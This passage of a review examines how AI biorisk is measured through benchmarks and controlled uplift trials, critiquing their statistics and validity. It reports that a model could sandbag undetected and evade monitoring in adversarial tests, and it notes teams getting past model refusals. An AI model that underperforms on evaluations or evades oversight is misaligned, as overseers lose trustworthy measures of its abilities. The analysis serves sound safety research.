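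SecureBio also runs agentic tests, in which the model carries out a long task with software tools. In one, the model has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards reached 78% to 107% of the original tools' performance, depending on the task. In another test, on the screening of DNA orders, an early version of the model with OpenAI's outer filters switched off refused only 2.1% of requests, while previous models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request.

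### What OpenAI added for GPT-6.2

Testers call a benchmark saturated when models score so near the top that its scores no longer distinguish between them. Developers then need harder material, but it is difficult to write a question that the best model can't answer and that has an answer everyone accepts. OpenAI still uses the older sets. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for life-science research, lists virology troubleshooting in its contents alongside newer tests, such as predicting how altered proteins function. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI tried several approaches without quiz questions, and Turner (2026) picked out those he had not seen before in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*.

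Bio-Probe tests how well a model predicts experimental results. OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics who had obtained them in 2025 or 2026 and not yet shared them publicly. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Because the results are unpublished, the model can't have memorised them from its training data, a persistent concern with public question sets. The set is small, so only a large difference between two models would mean much. If each result were one yes-or-no prediction, someone tossing a coin would get 14 or more of the 21 right about 9% of the time.

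EUREKA-Bench measures whether a model can invent and implement new computational methods, such as one for predicting a protein's stability. Each method gets one grade for how accurately it predicts results the model has not seen and another for how novel it is. OpenAI reasons that scientific creativity could open routes to a threat that nobody has anticipated and that question writers therefore could not have covered. But the benchmark does not test for any particular misuse, and most biologists would welcome a high score, so OpenAI would still have to argue that general inventiveness makes a model dangerous.

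A third evaluation, by Sequitur Research, simulates an automated laboratory. GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design checks on its own results, in a project that would take weeks in a real laboratory. It also had to run the instruments, handle the samples, interpret the data and recover from mistakes without further instructions. This is closer to laboratory work than picking statements from a list. But a simulator can only produce the mishaps its designers included, and this one assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, closer to what a state programme would have than a lone amateur. OpenAI wrote that it did "not yet have an indicative threshold" for a worrying result.

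OpenAI described all of these tests as exploratory. The contents page of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists such assessments alongside separate groups of evaluations for High and Critical biological capability, the two levels at which the company requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI rated the model High. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that scores had fallen slightly on the High-level tests and improved slightly overall on the Critical-level tests.

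VCT was about the troubleshooting that a novice might need from a chatbot. The newer evaluations cover prediction, invention and running a laboratory, which are a researcher's abilities. They are more relevant to what a skilled team could do with an AI system, or to what the system could do with little human help.

### The dispute over validity

Steph Batalis, a biochemist at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests reading an evaluation the way students read a paper in a journal club. In *What Did We Actually Measure*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking what the testers measured and what claims that supports. In her example, many people can't name the capital of Laos unprompted but would pick Vientiane from a list that also offers London, Paris and Rome. Recognising an answer is a different ability from recalling it, and a multiple-choice score is direct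 evidence only of recognition.

She makes a similar point about planted errors. In one part of LAB-Bench, a widely used question set from the research organisation FutureHouse, the designers inserted mistakes into published laboratory protocols and the model has to find them. When a real experiment fails, the protocol may be correct and the fault may lie in a reagent or an unsteady hand. Ho and Berg add that an attacker could look up the correct version. OpenAI now runs these protocol questions in an open-ended form, so the model can no longer recognise the right answer among a set of options, but the errors are still artificial.

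VCT does better on the same two questions because its writers started from practical problems. It measures whether a model can identify the true statements about a written description of a laboratory problem. The results support the claim that models have much of the knowledge specialists use in troubleshooting. Concluding that a model could coach a beginner through the work also requires assuming that the beginner would notice the problem, describe it properly and have the manual skill to carry out the advice.

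Ho and Berg reviewed the evaluations of eight companies, looking for such gaps. They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They complained that the public question sets were saturated and that the private ones were very hard to interpret. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reported an internet-only baseline of 25% in one trial and set a threshold for concern at five times the baseline. That would be 125%, which is impossible if the scale stops at 100%, and the card did not give the scale. They also found little coverage of the obstacles that sceptics stress, especially manual skill and access to a laboratory.

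They nevertheless thought Anthropic was largely right to turn on its stronger protections for that model. This is consistent, because a company that has promised to act unless it can rule out a danger needs much less evidence than one trying to prove the danger exists. They also doubted that manual skill is as central as some sceptics claim, since expert virologists treat it as one bottleneck among several.

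*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) took a harder line, urging policymakers to develop more precise threat models and realistic, controlled assessments, and not to mandate tests that lack theoretical validity or rigour. Turner's own review was published in the summer of 2026. Turner (2026) writes in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* that the review covers hundreds of papers and deals mostly with what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. He nonetheless calls the field's work "really great".

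Nobody knows how much a given rise in a benchmark score increases the potential for harm. A ten-point rise on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) might make no difference to an attacker, or it might make a model useful to one for the first time. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* acknowledges that the link between scores and potential harm is "poorly understood". It draws a comparison with coding agents, which improved steadily on benchmarks for some time and then quite suddenly became good enough for a lot of everyday work.

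### Whether a low score can rule danger out

SecureBio makes that concession while defending benchmarks. It builds and licenses them, so it has an interest in the outcome, though it lists the method's faults more fully than most critics do. It argues on practical grounds that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and a fraction of that to run again, while a laboratory trial large enough to be informative costs millions and may be out of date when the next model appears. Drug developers similarly test a compound on cells before trying it on patients.

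The logical argument is that a benchmark can be informative only when a model does badly. A model that does badly on virology questions, and clearly lacks the knowledge, probably can't help an attacker, but one that scores well may or may not be able to. Ho and Berg also accept this argument.

How much comfort a low score gives depends on how often a dangerous model would get one. Write D for "the model could give dangerous help" and L for "it scores low". By Bayes' rule,

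P(D | L) = P(L | D) P(D) / [P(L | D) P(D) + P(L | not D) P(not D)]

Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a harmless model would score low 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would score low only 2% of the time, a low score reduces the 30% to about 1%. If a dangerous model would score low 40% of the time, a low score reduces it only to about 15%, which is far too high to rule out danger. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion depends on P(L | D), the probability that a dangerous model would score low, and testers don't know its real value.

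Whether a low score shows that a model lacks an ability depends mostly on elicitation, the work of getting the model to perform as well as it can. Leaked answers inflate scores, so they can't make a model look safer than it is, but poor elicitation can, because a determined user may add better tools, further training or more patience than the tester did. Refusals are the simplest case. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the version with safeguards refused the DNA-screening task outright, while a version without them set a new record on it. A tester who had seen only the first version and counted refusals as failures would have reported that the model lacked the ability.

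Testers can remove safeguards if the developer co-operates, but it is harder to deal with a model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could do this undetected in adversarial tests, where researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. GPT-6.2 Astra then showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz wrote that this made him uneasy about the small declines in biology scores, mainly because he worries about sandbagging in general. Nobody has shown that the model held back on a biology test. The declines could equally be noise or a real loss of ability, and the scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

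The same caution applies to a reassuring finding from outside the benchmarks. OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether GPT-6.2 Astra, without its safeguards, would come up with new biological threats. They judged that it "shows weakness" at this and struggled to combine known ideas creatively. OpenAI had told them to keep their prompts minimal and open-ended, like those of a non-specialist looking for ideas. Their judgment is therefore decent evidence of how the model would perform for such a person, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform for a team of specialists who know which ideas to pursue.

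For smaller and older models, a low score after serious attempts at elicitation is still a fairly good reason to worry less, and the tests are cheap to run. The older question sets no longer offer this reassurance about the leading models, whose scores on them are no longer low. A developer can now rule out an ability in these models only if its newest tests cover that ability and the models still fail them. These tests have the shortest record and the fewest agreed thresholds.

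SecureBio would like to link benchmarks to trials with human participants. If the model in a trial failed to help participants avoid a common mistake, testers could look for the same failure in benchmark questions about that method, then check whether the next model repeats it. A few expensive trials could thus help testers interpret many cheap benchmark scores. SecureBio counts only one trial so far as large enough, a laboratory study by Active Site.

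## Controlled trials of planning and problem-solving

In some of the controlled trials that supply the comparison Casagrande wanted, participants only write plans or answer questions, on paper or on a computer. Because nobody handles microbes, the organisers can study parts of an attack that would be irresponsible to rehearse.

RAND and OpenAI each published a controlled trial in January 2024, and neither reported a statistically significant benefit from using the model. Two years later, a study of newer models found a large benefit. Better models are probably the main reason, but the organisers also made different choices about whom to recruit, what the comparison group could use, whether the model could refuse and how to score the work.

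### The common design

The organisers assign people to groups at random, so any difference in talent between the groups is due to chance, and a statistical test can estimate how large a gap chance would produce. The baseline group usually has only the internet, and everyone does the same tasks. Experts then grade the results without knowing who had the model, because a grader who already believes chatbots are dangerous might score a plan that came from one too generously.

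Few of the trials fully meet this standard. Recruiting and vetting people for work on biological weapons is expensive, and each trial teaches its participants information that the organisers would prefer them not to have. OpenAI gave this as one reason for stopping at 100 people.

### RAND's teams of attackers

In the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) compared 12 teams of three researchers playing attackers. The attackers in the four scenarios ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had "LLM A" and one also had "LLM B". The study did not identify the models, which dated from the summer of 2023 and had their safeguards on. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could work on it for up to 80 hours.

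Four experts in biology and four in security graded the plans for feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored each plan separately, met for two days to argue about their differences, and then gave final scores. Mouton and colleagues combined the two halves into one measure:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

A plan that scores 3 on both halves gets 3.0, while one that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2. The formula gives uneven plans lower scores because an attack needs both halves to work.

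Teams with a model scored slightly worse on average (3.30) than teams with only the internet (3.52). If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur 64% of the time (p = 0.64), far above the usual cut-off of 5%. None of the plans was good enough to guide a real attack.

With so few teams, this is weak evidence that the models were useless. Mouton and colleagues estimated that their trial could have detected a change of about one point, and that detecting a change of 0.22 would have required ten times as many teams. The test statistic they reported implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8, so a model that improved plans by half a point could easily have produced this result.

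A single unusual team could also move the averages. The internet-only team in the fourth scenario used the first page of its plan to dispute the scenario's premise, and it scored lowest of the four baseline teams. In the full results, teams with LLM A beat the baseline by 0.12 points. Without that scenario, they would have trailed the baseline by 0.25 points.

The chat records and interviews suggest why the models helped so little. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most of its users went back to searching the web. LLM B answered more readily, but in small pieces that users had to check. One team that used LLM B thought the benefit "may be a net neutral" once they counted the work of checking.

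### What became of the preliminary result

In his December 2023 statement to the Senate forum, Casagrande had described an apparently different result from the same project. He said teams with a model planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better" than teams without one, but that there was no significant difference on the scientific side.

The results in the final report don't support the word "significantly". On operational feasibility, teams with LLM A scored 0.88 points higher than the baseline (p = 0.14), and teams with LLM B scored 0.25 points lower. Across both models, the gain was 0.31 points (p = 0.41). On biological feasibility, teams with a model scored 0.75 points lower than the baseline, a difference that was also well short of statistical significance.

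Casagrande called the finding preliminary. He may have seen provisional scores, since plans lost more than half a point on average when the graders discussed them, or he may have been describing LLM A alone. The operational gain is also less worrying when considered alongside the biology scores. In the third scenario, the team with LLM A scored 4.50 for operations, 1.5 points more than the internet-only team, but its operation was based on mistaken biology, for which it scored 1.25, the lowest biology score of any team.

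Casagrande attributed the lack of scientific gains to models that made too many errors to support a project with many steps and to researchers who were not used to working with them. He expected both problems to fade.

In a later RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) were much more alarmed. They argued from a series of examples that models could already guide motivated users. These examples lack a comparison group, so they don't overturn the 2024 trial, but that trial's result applies to two models that are now more than three years old.

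### OpenAI's experts and students

OpenAI ran its trial on GPT-4 with Gryphon's help, and Casagrande was a co-author. It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had GPT-4 as well as the internet. The experts used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard version.

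Gryphon wrote five tasks covering stages from choosing an agent to releasing it. Each task involved a different agent so that no participant would learn a complete process. A virologist at Gryphon graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second expert checked the grades.

With GPT-4, the experts' average accuracy rose by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness, meaning how many of the necessary details an answer contained, rose by 0.82 for the experts and 0.41 for the students. People with the model didn't finish faster or find the tasks easier. None of the differences passed OpenAI's test for significance, and the company concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

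Walsh argued that both trials were too limited to support definitive conclusions, and that readers should treat them as opportunities to shape better research. A stronger objection to OpenAI's analysis was that the trial had found a real effect, which the statistics obscured.

### Whether a correction hid the effect

The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by luck. If a model has no effect, a single test at the usual cut-off will still give a false alarm one time in 20. OpenAI tested two groups of people on five tasks and five measures. If it ran one test for each combination, that makes 50, and if the tests were independent the chance of at least one false alarm would be

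1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction to guard against false positives from running many tests. The correction divides the significance cut-off by the number of tests, so with 50 tests, a result would need a p-value below 0.05/50, or 0.001. Such a strict cut-off also makes real effects easy to miss, particularly with just 25 people in each group.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have corrected for multiple comparisons. In his view, researchers need the correction when they test many unrelated comparisons without a hypothesis. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that a model makes people more accurate, and needed only one test. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only that measure and made no adjustment for other comparisons.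 Marcus thought the mistake was probably innocent, but that the company had under-reported a risk.

Marcus seems to be right on this point. OpenAI wrote that missing a real danger could be far worse than raising a false alarm, and a strict correction makes missing one more likely. Still, someone who knows the results can pick the measure that gives the answer they want. Marcus asked for a repeat with more experts and a single test registered in advance, which would have removed any suspicion of this.

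His other calculations are less convincing. He noted that on each of the five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to five coins all landing heads, a chance of 1 in 32. But the same people did all five tasks, so the comparisons are not independent. If the stronger biologists happened to be in the GPT-4 group, all five would tend to favor GPT-4.

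Marcus also pointed out that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that mark, against one of the 25 without it. He took this to mean that experts with GPT-4 were four times as likely to succeed. But if five of the 50 experts would have succeeded in either group, random assignment would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

Even a clearly statistically significant result would not have shown whether an extra 0.88 points matters. OpenAI said it did not know how large an improvement in access to information would be dangerous. Statistical significance depends partly on the size of the trial, so a large trial can detect a gain too small to matter, and a small one can fail to detect a dangerous gain.

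### A large gain with the models of 2025

The next large study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), used much better models. Novices could use several together, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for the later part of the study, Claude Opus 4. The study came from Scale AI, an AI data company, and SecureBio, which built several of the eight question sets. The sets included the virology test VCT, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

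Novices with models scored 27.7% on VCT, while controls with only the internet scored 5.1%. On a set about human pathogens, the scores were 41.3% and 10.4%. Novices with models did better than the controls on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology task. Everyone had received the key scientific paper for it, which removed much of the searching that a model might have helped with, and the organisers had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

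Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer rather than the share of answers that are right. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times the baseline. The phrase "four times as accurate" may leave readers unaware that novices with models still got more than 80% of their answers wrong.

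The novices beat the expert baseline on three of the four question sets that had one. The experts had scored 22.2% on VCT and 31.0% on the human pathogen set. They did better than the novices on general molecular biology, scoring 32.5% against 25.3%. The experts had worked without models and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the results don't measure how novices with models compare with experts who also have them.

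Only part of this study was a standard randomised trial. The organisers randomly assigned conditions and tasks to the 47 participants with a scientific or technical background, who each worked under one condition, usually on a single long task. Only ten people, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered the written questions, and they alternated between working with and without models. Differences in talent matter less when each person serves as their own comparison, but this group was small, and some of the participants had already tested language models. Everyone also knew when they had a model, because there is no placebo for a chatbot, and this could have affected how hard they tried.

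Even so, a rise from 5% to 28% on VCT is hard to explain by chance or enthusiasm. It is much stronger evidence of uplift than either 2024 trial provided, though for a narrower kind of work. RAND's teams had to invent a whole plan, while these novices mostly answered set questions with known answers, which the models were already very good at.

### Novices who held the models back

The models often did better alone than novices who used them. On the molecular biology set, a model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the novices' score. On LAB-Bench, it scored 60.5%, compared with 42.2% for the novices.

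The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggested that people add more on open-ended tasks. But a few participants found some of the exam's questions posted online, which may also explain the difference. The organisers stopped collecting data on that set early because of this.

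Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score better. Most of them tried to check the answers, but overruling a better-informed model usually makes the result worse. People with and without models both overestimated their own accuracy. When they said they were 100% confident, those with models were right about 45% of the time and those without about 35%. That overconfidence would be a serious handicap in a real project with many steps.

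An uplift trial therefore measures the users as well as the model. Results can improve because people have learned to use models better, or because a newer model takes less skill to use. Zhang and colleagues saw the gap between novices and models as a sign that people had not yet learned to get all the help the models could give. If so, a trial that finds a small gain this year may underestimate how much the same model will help people next year.

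### What the comparison group may use

OpenAI disqualified anyone in its baseline group who used generative AI, and Zhang and colleagues told their baseline group to switch to a view of Google without AI summaries. Both trials therefore measured the gain from AI over an internet without it.

Even that internet was a stronger baseline than OpenAI had expected. Its staff found that dangerous instructions and advice on fixing failed experiments were easy to find. OpenAI inferred that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to hold attackers back than a lack of information.

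In November 2026 Reflection AI chose a very different baseline: Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model that anyone can download. The trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared Kimi K3 with Beam, the company's first open-weight model. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a past pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, with no other sources allowed, and aliases hid which model was which. The report's account of the trial mentions neither random assignment nor blind grading.

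The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's points, and without this person the group's mean falls to about 1.1. Two of the three people who scored above zero used Kimi K3. If the models were equally helpful, at least two of the three would be in the Kimi K3 group half the time by chance.

Reflection AI wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from models already in circulation. A comparison with Kimi K3 suits that purpose, but it covers only part of the total:

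(Beam − internet) = (Beam − Kimi K3) + (Kimi K3 − internet)

The trial estimated the middle term. It could not estimate the last term because it had no internet-only group, so it could miss a large total built up by earlier models.

Reflection AI nonetheless concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The low scores give this some support despite the missing baseline, because a person who scores zero with a model has gained nothing measurable from it. But one of the ten people scored 56, which is compatible with anywhere from under 1% to about 45% of novices achieving a high score. The company treated this person as an outlier, which is sensible for comparing averages, but the score may be the most important result in the trial for someone worried about a rare attacker who succeeds.

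### Skill and refusals

In OpenAI's trial, the experts gained more than three times as much accuracy as the students. Marcus took this as a reason to worry mainly about experts. But the experts had a version of GPT-4 that never refused on safety grounds, so their larger gain could have come from their expertise, the missing safeguards, or both. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have had to give some students the unrestricted version or some experts the standard one.

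A simple text search found refusals in only about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts', but students still spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get round them. OpenAI said its students were more experienced than intended, with a median age of 25, and declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general.

RAND added three teams to its third scenario to look at skill more directly. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs, and their plans scored lowest and third-lowest of all 15, even with a model. The third team was expert in getting past models' refusals but had no background in biology or operations. Its plan scored highest, with a viability score of 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attributed this to the team's careful reading of published research, which depended little on its skill with the model. The team's plan also skipped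 the graders' discussion, which had lowered every other team's score, so its lead is probably exaggerated. Still, the best and worst teams were about four points apart, far more than any average difference between teams with and without a model.

Zhang and colleagues reported that Anthropic found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon in its novice trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, which contributed to the stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. They added that some earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants. In groups that small, one unusually capable person can change the result, as happened in a trial of Kimi K3.

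Biologists with PhD-level training seem to have benefited more from each new model. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview he recorded for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in January 2026, said Anthropic's research showed such people getting "meaningfully better" at weapons-relevant tasks. A few months later, every plan produced by the biologists who worked with Claude Mythos Preview still had critical shortcomings. Both findings can hold because a plan can improve a good deal and still fail. Experts start closer to a workable plan than novices do, so a smaller improvement could be enough to complete it.

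Whether organisers should leave the safeguards on depends on what they want to learn. A trial with safeguards on, such as RAND's, tests the product that people could use at the time, and a null result may mean either that the model lacked the knowledge or that it kept refusing. A trial without safeguards matters more for open-weight models, since users can retrain them to stop refusing. In Reflection AI's trial, Beam's users may have done worse partly because Beam refuses more. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. The two models scored almost the same on the human pathogen questions, at 61% and 60%, so Beam's apparent safety advantage might disappear if its refusals were removed.

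Zhang and colleagues reported that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming safeguards, and concluded that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. The figure probably doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It comes from participants' written comments, which may not mention every refusal. VCT also excludes explicitly hazardous material, so many of its questions would have given a model little reason to refuse. The result is better evidence that safeguards rarely block ordinary virology questions than that they fail to stop someone who asks for a weapon.

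### Grading a plan that nobody will carry out

OpenAI's graders were blinded to who had used GPT-4, but they might sometimes have guessed, because answers written with the model tended to be longer and to include more relevant details. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that novices with models wrote about 38 more words per response and used more step-by-step lists. OpenAI also wondered whether its gains in completeness came from better knowledge or just from the chatbot writing out details that a person who found them on the web might not bother to copy.

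The scoring formula can also change the result. OpenAI gave no credit for advanced steps if a participant had missed a basic one, because the early mistake would stop the work. Reflection AI judged 14 parts of each plan as pass or fail, weighted them by importance, and based a fifth of the final score on how far the plan got before it failed. Strict rules like these are realistic, but they can hide improvement. If nearly everyone scores zero, a model that helped people go from very bad plans to poor ones would appear to have had no effect. A more lenient scale would show the improvement, but it would also give credit to plans that could never work.

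In the Claude Opus 4 trial, Anthropic's threshold for concern was five times the baseline. A model could have reached that threshold if the multiple applied to odds, which is how Zhang and colleagues expressed their result. With a baseline of 25%, a score of 62.5% would be enough. If a developer reports the multiple without the underlying scores, readers cannot tell how close a model came to the threshold.

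Graders compare each participant's plan with a scoring guide, and secrecy limits how good that comparison can be. Reflection AI's advisers left several key requirements out of their guide to keep it from becoming a source of dangerous information. A participant could therefore have earned full marks for a plan that would fail at one of the missing steps.

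## Controlled trials in the laboratory

Long before chatbots, scholars of biological weapons argued that a good plan might fail because people who have only written instructions lack tacit knowledge, the skill that comes with practice. If they are right, an AI model could greatly improve someone's answers but do little for their experiments. Two American teams have tested this by putting beginners in a wet lab, some with a model and some with only the internet.

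### The argument from past weapons programmes

Much of the evidence comes from the Soviet Union. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes an anthrax weapon that scientists designed at a Russian institute. They sent samples and extensive protocols to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, but the staff could not produce the weapon until a team from the institute came to work with them. Adapting the process to the factory's equipment, staff and surroundings took three more years of testing. The factory needed five years in all, and the finished weapon differed from the original. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports that a smallpox weapon had the same problems.

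*Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production plant in Kazakhstan, similarly concluded that building a weapon takes the accumulated experience of the people who build it, as well as money, recipes and equipment. Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of science and technology, also studied the Soviet anthrax work. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), she compared it with Iraq's supposed mobile weapons laboratories and two experiments in synthetic genomics, and argued that social factors as well as technical ones had shaped American threat assessments.

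Some tacit knowledge belongs to one person, who may not realise that a small habit makes an experiment work. Some belongs to a team and disappears when the team splits up, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) traces the effects of management and working conditions in the American and Soviet bioweapons programmes, and in the smaller efforts of South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. It finds that secrecy added to the difficulties, because people who must hide their work can't freely share what they learn.

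These cases are good evidence that documents alone don't transfer skill. They are weaker evidence that a lack of skill stops a determined group permanently. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) discussed Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*. They admired her interviews with veterans of the programmes but noted that the Soviet Union went on to produce hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. Lynn Eden also asked whether the book's argument would survive new gene-editing tools, and how anyone would know.

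Unlike a written protocol, a chatbot can answer questions and examine a photograph of a failed experiment, which provides some of the help that visiting scientists gave at Stepnogorsk. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues, however, that a chatbot's advice is still only written instruction, and that a beginner can't tell when it is wrong.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, who had never done wet-lab work. Their task, which takes about three days, was to get harmless bacteria to take up a gene and make a human protein. Five of them, chosen at random, had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. Everyone could try twice.

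On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a split at least this favourable to it would still happen about one time in four. After the second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had finished. A chemical test then confirmed the protein for only three people with the model and two without it. If the model made no difference, a split at least that favourable to it would happen exactly half the time.

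Experts helped any participant who got stuck, so even these counts don't show how participants would have managed alone. The help probably raised the success rate in both groups and may have narrowed the gap between them.

The team's observations of the volunteers were more informative. In earlier practice runs, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features, and its replies repeatedly directed them to press a red button that their machines did not have. The o1 model seemed to fix this, but its replies were so long that reading them slowed people down.

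Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should aim for rich description instead of statistical significance, since people differ too much and success is too hard to measure. They would record each participant's mistakes, step by step. These records are useful, but a company deciding whether to release a model also needs some idea of how much the model helps, which it can't get from a description of ten people. For a very persistent attacker, they suggested at least 100 people in the group with the model, because organisers would want to detect help that works about 1% of the time. Even with 100 people, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that the group would contain no such success.

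### Eight weeks at Active Site

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial fifteen times as large. Active Site, a wet-lab non-profit near Boston, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

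An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to work with language models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The first group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Firewalls blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the second group. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

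The participants had five tasks. The three that the organisers called the core were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these represent the work of recovering a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two were a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. For safety, the organisers used harmless materials and made the tasks independent of one another, so nobody practised a dangerous procedure from start to finish.

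Participants received goals but no protocols. They had to work out which methods to use and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which participants had used a model. Before the trial began, the organisers publicly registered their main measure, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

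Vogel, a leading scholar of tacit knowledge, sat on the trial's advisory board and so had a say in how to test it. The Packard Foundation, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum funded the trial. Sentinel Bio and the Forum each had a representative on the board, and the AI developers behind the Forum would welcome a finding of no uplift. Hong and colleagues state that funders gave advice but had no authority over the design. The registration and blind judging would also have made it hard to bias the result.

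### Four people against five

Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

A simple calculation shows where that number comes from. Suppose the models did nothing, and each of the nine successes landed in one group or the other by the toss of a coin. The group with models would get four or more of the nine with a probability of

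382/512 ≈ 0.75

which is close to the exact P-value. The result is therefore just what useless models would tend to produce, but moderately helpful ones could easily have produced it too. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. With one more success in the group with models, the two rates would have been practically equal.

The trial had too little statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and roughly 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that gap 90% of the time. But the tasks turned out to be much harder than the organisers assumed, and a trial with few successes needs many more people. Forecasters surveyed by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters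 and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also expected the models to help more than they did.

For a conventional two-sided test with 80% power, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with models. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, this gives about 320 people per group, more than four times as many as Active Site had. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, and that would bring the figure down to about 250. By their own calculation, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

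The trial can't rule out that models doubled a novice's chance of finishing, but it is strong evidence against the effect size the organisers had planned for. If 40% of people with models could complete the core tasks, about 31 of the 77 people in that group should have done so, but only four did.

The successes were also concentrated among a few people. In a plain-language summary, Active Site reported that 12% of the internet group produced the virus and 18% assembled the DNA, or about nine and 14 people. If the two skills were unrelated, one or two people would have managed both, but five did. The main measure therefore depended a good deal on how many unusually capable people were assigned by chance to each group.

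Romero-Severson and colleagues had recommended choosing a task that almost nobody can finish without a model, so that any uplift would be easier to detect. Active Site's trial shows that a task this hard leaves too few successes to compare when the effect is moderate. It suits an experimenter who expects a large effect, because ten successes against none would be unmistakable.

### Progress short of completion

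The single tasks give a somewhat better picture, because more people completed them. These are the success rates that Active Site reported:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

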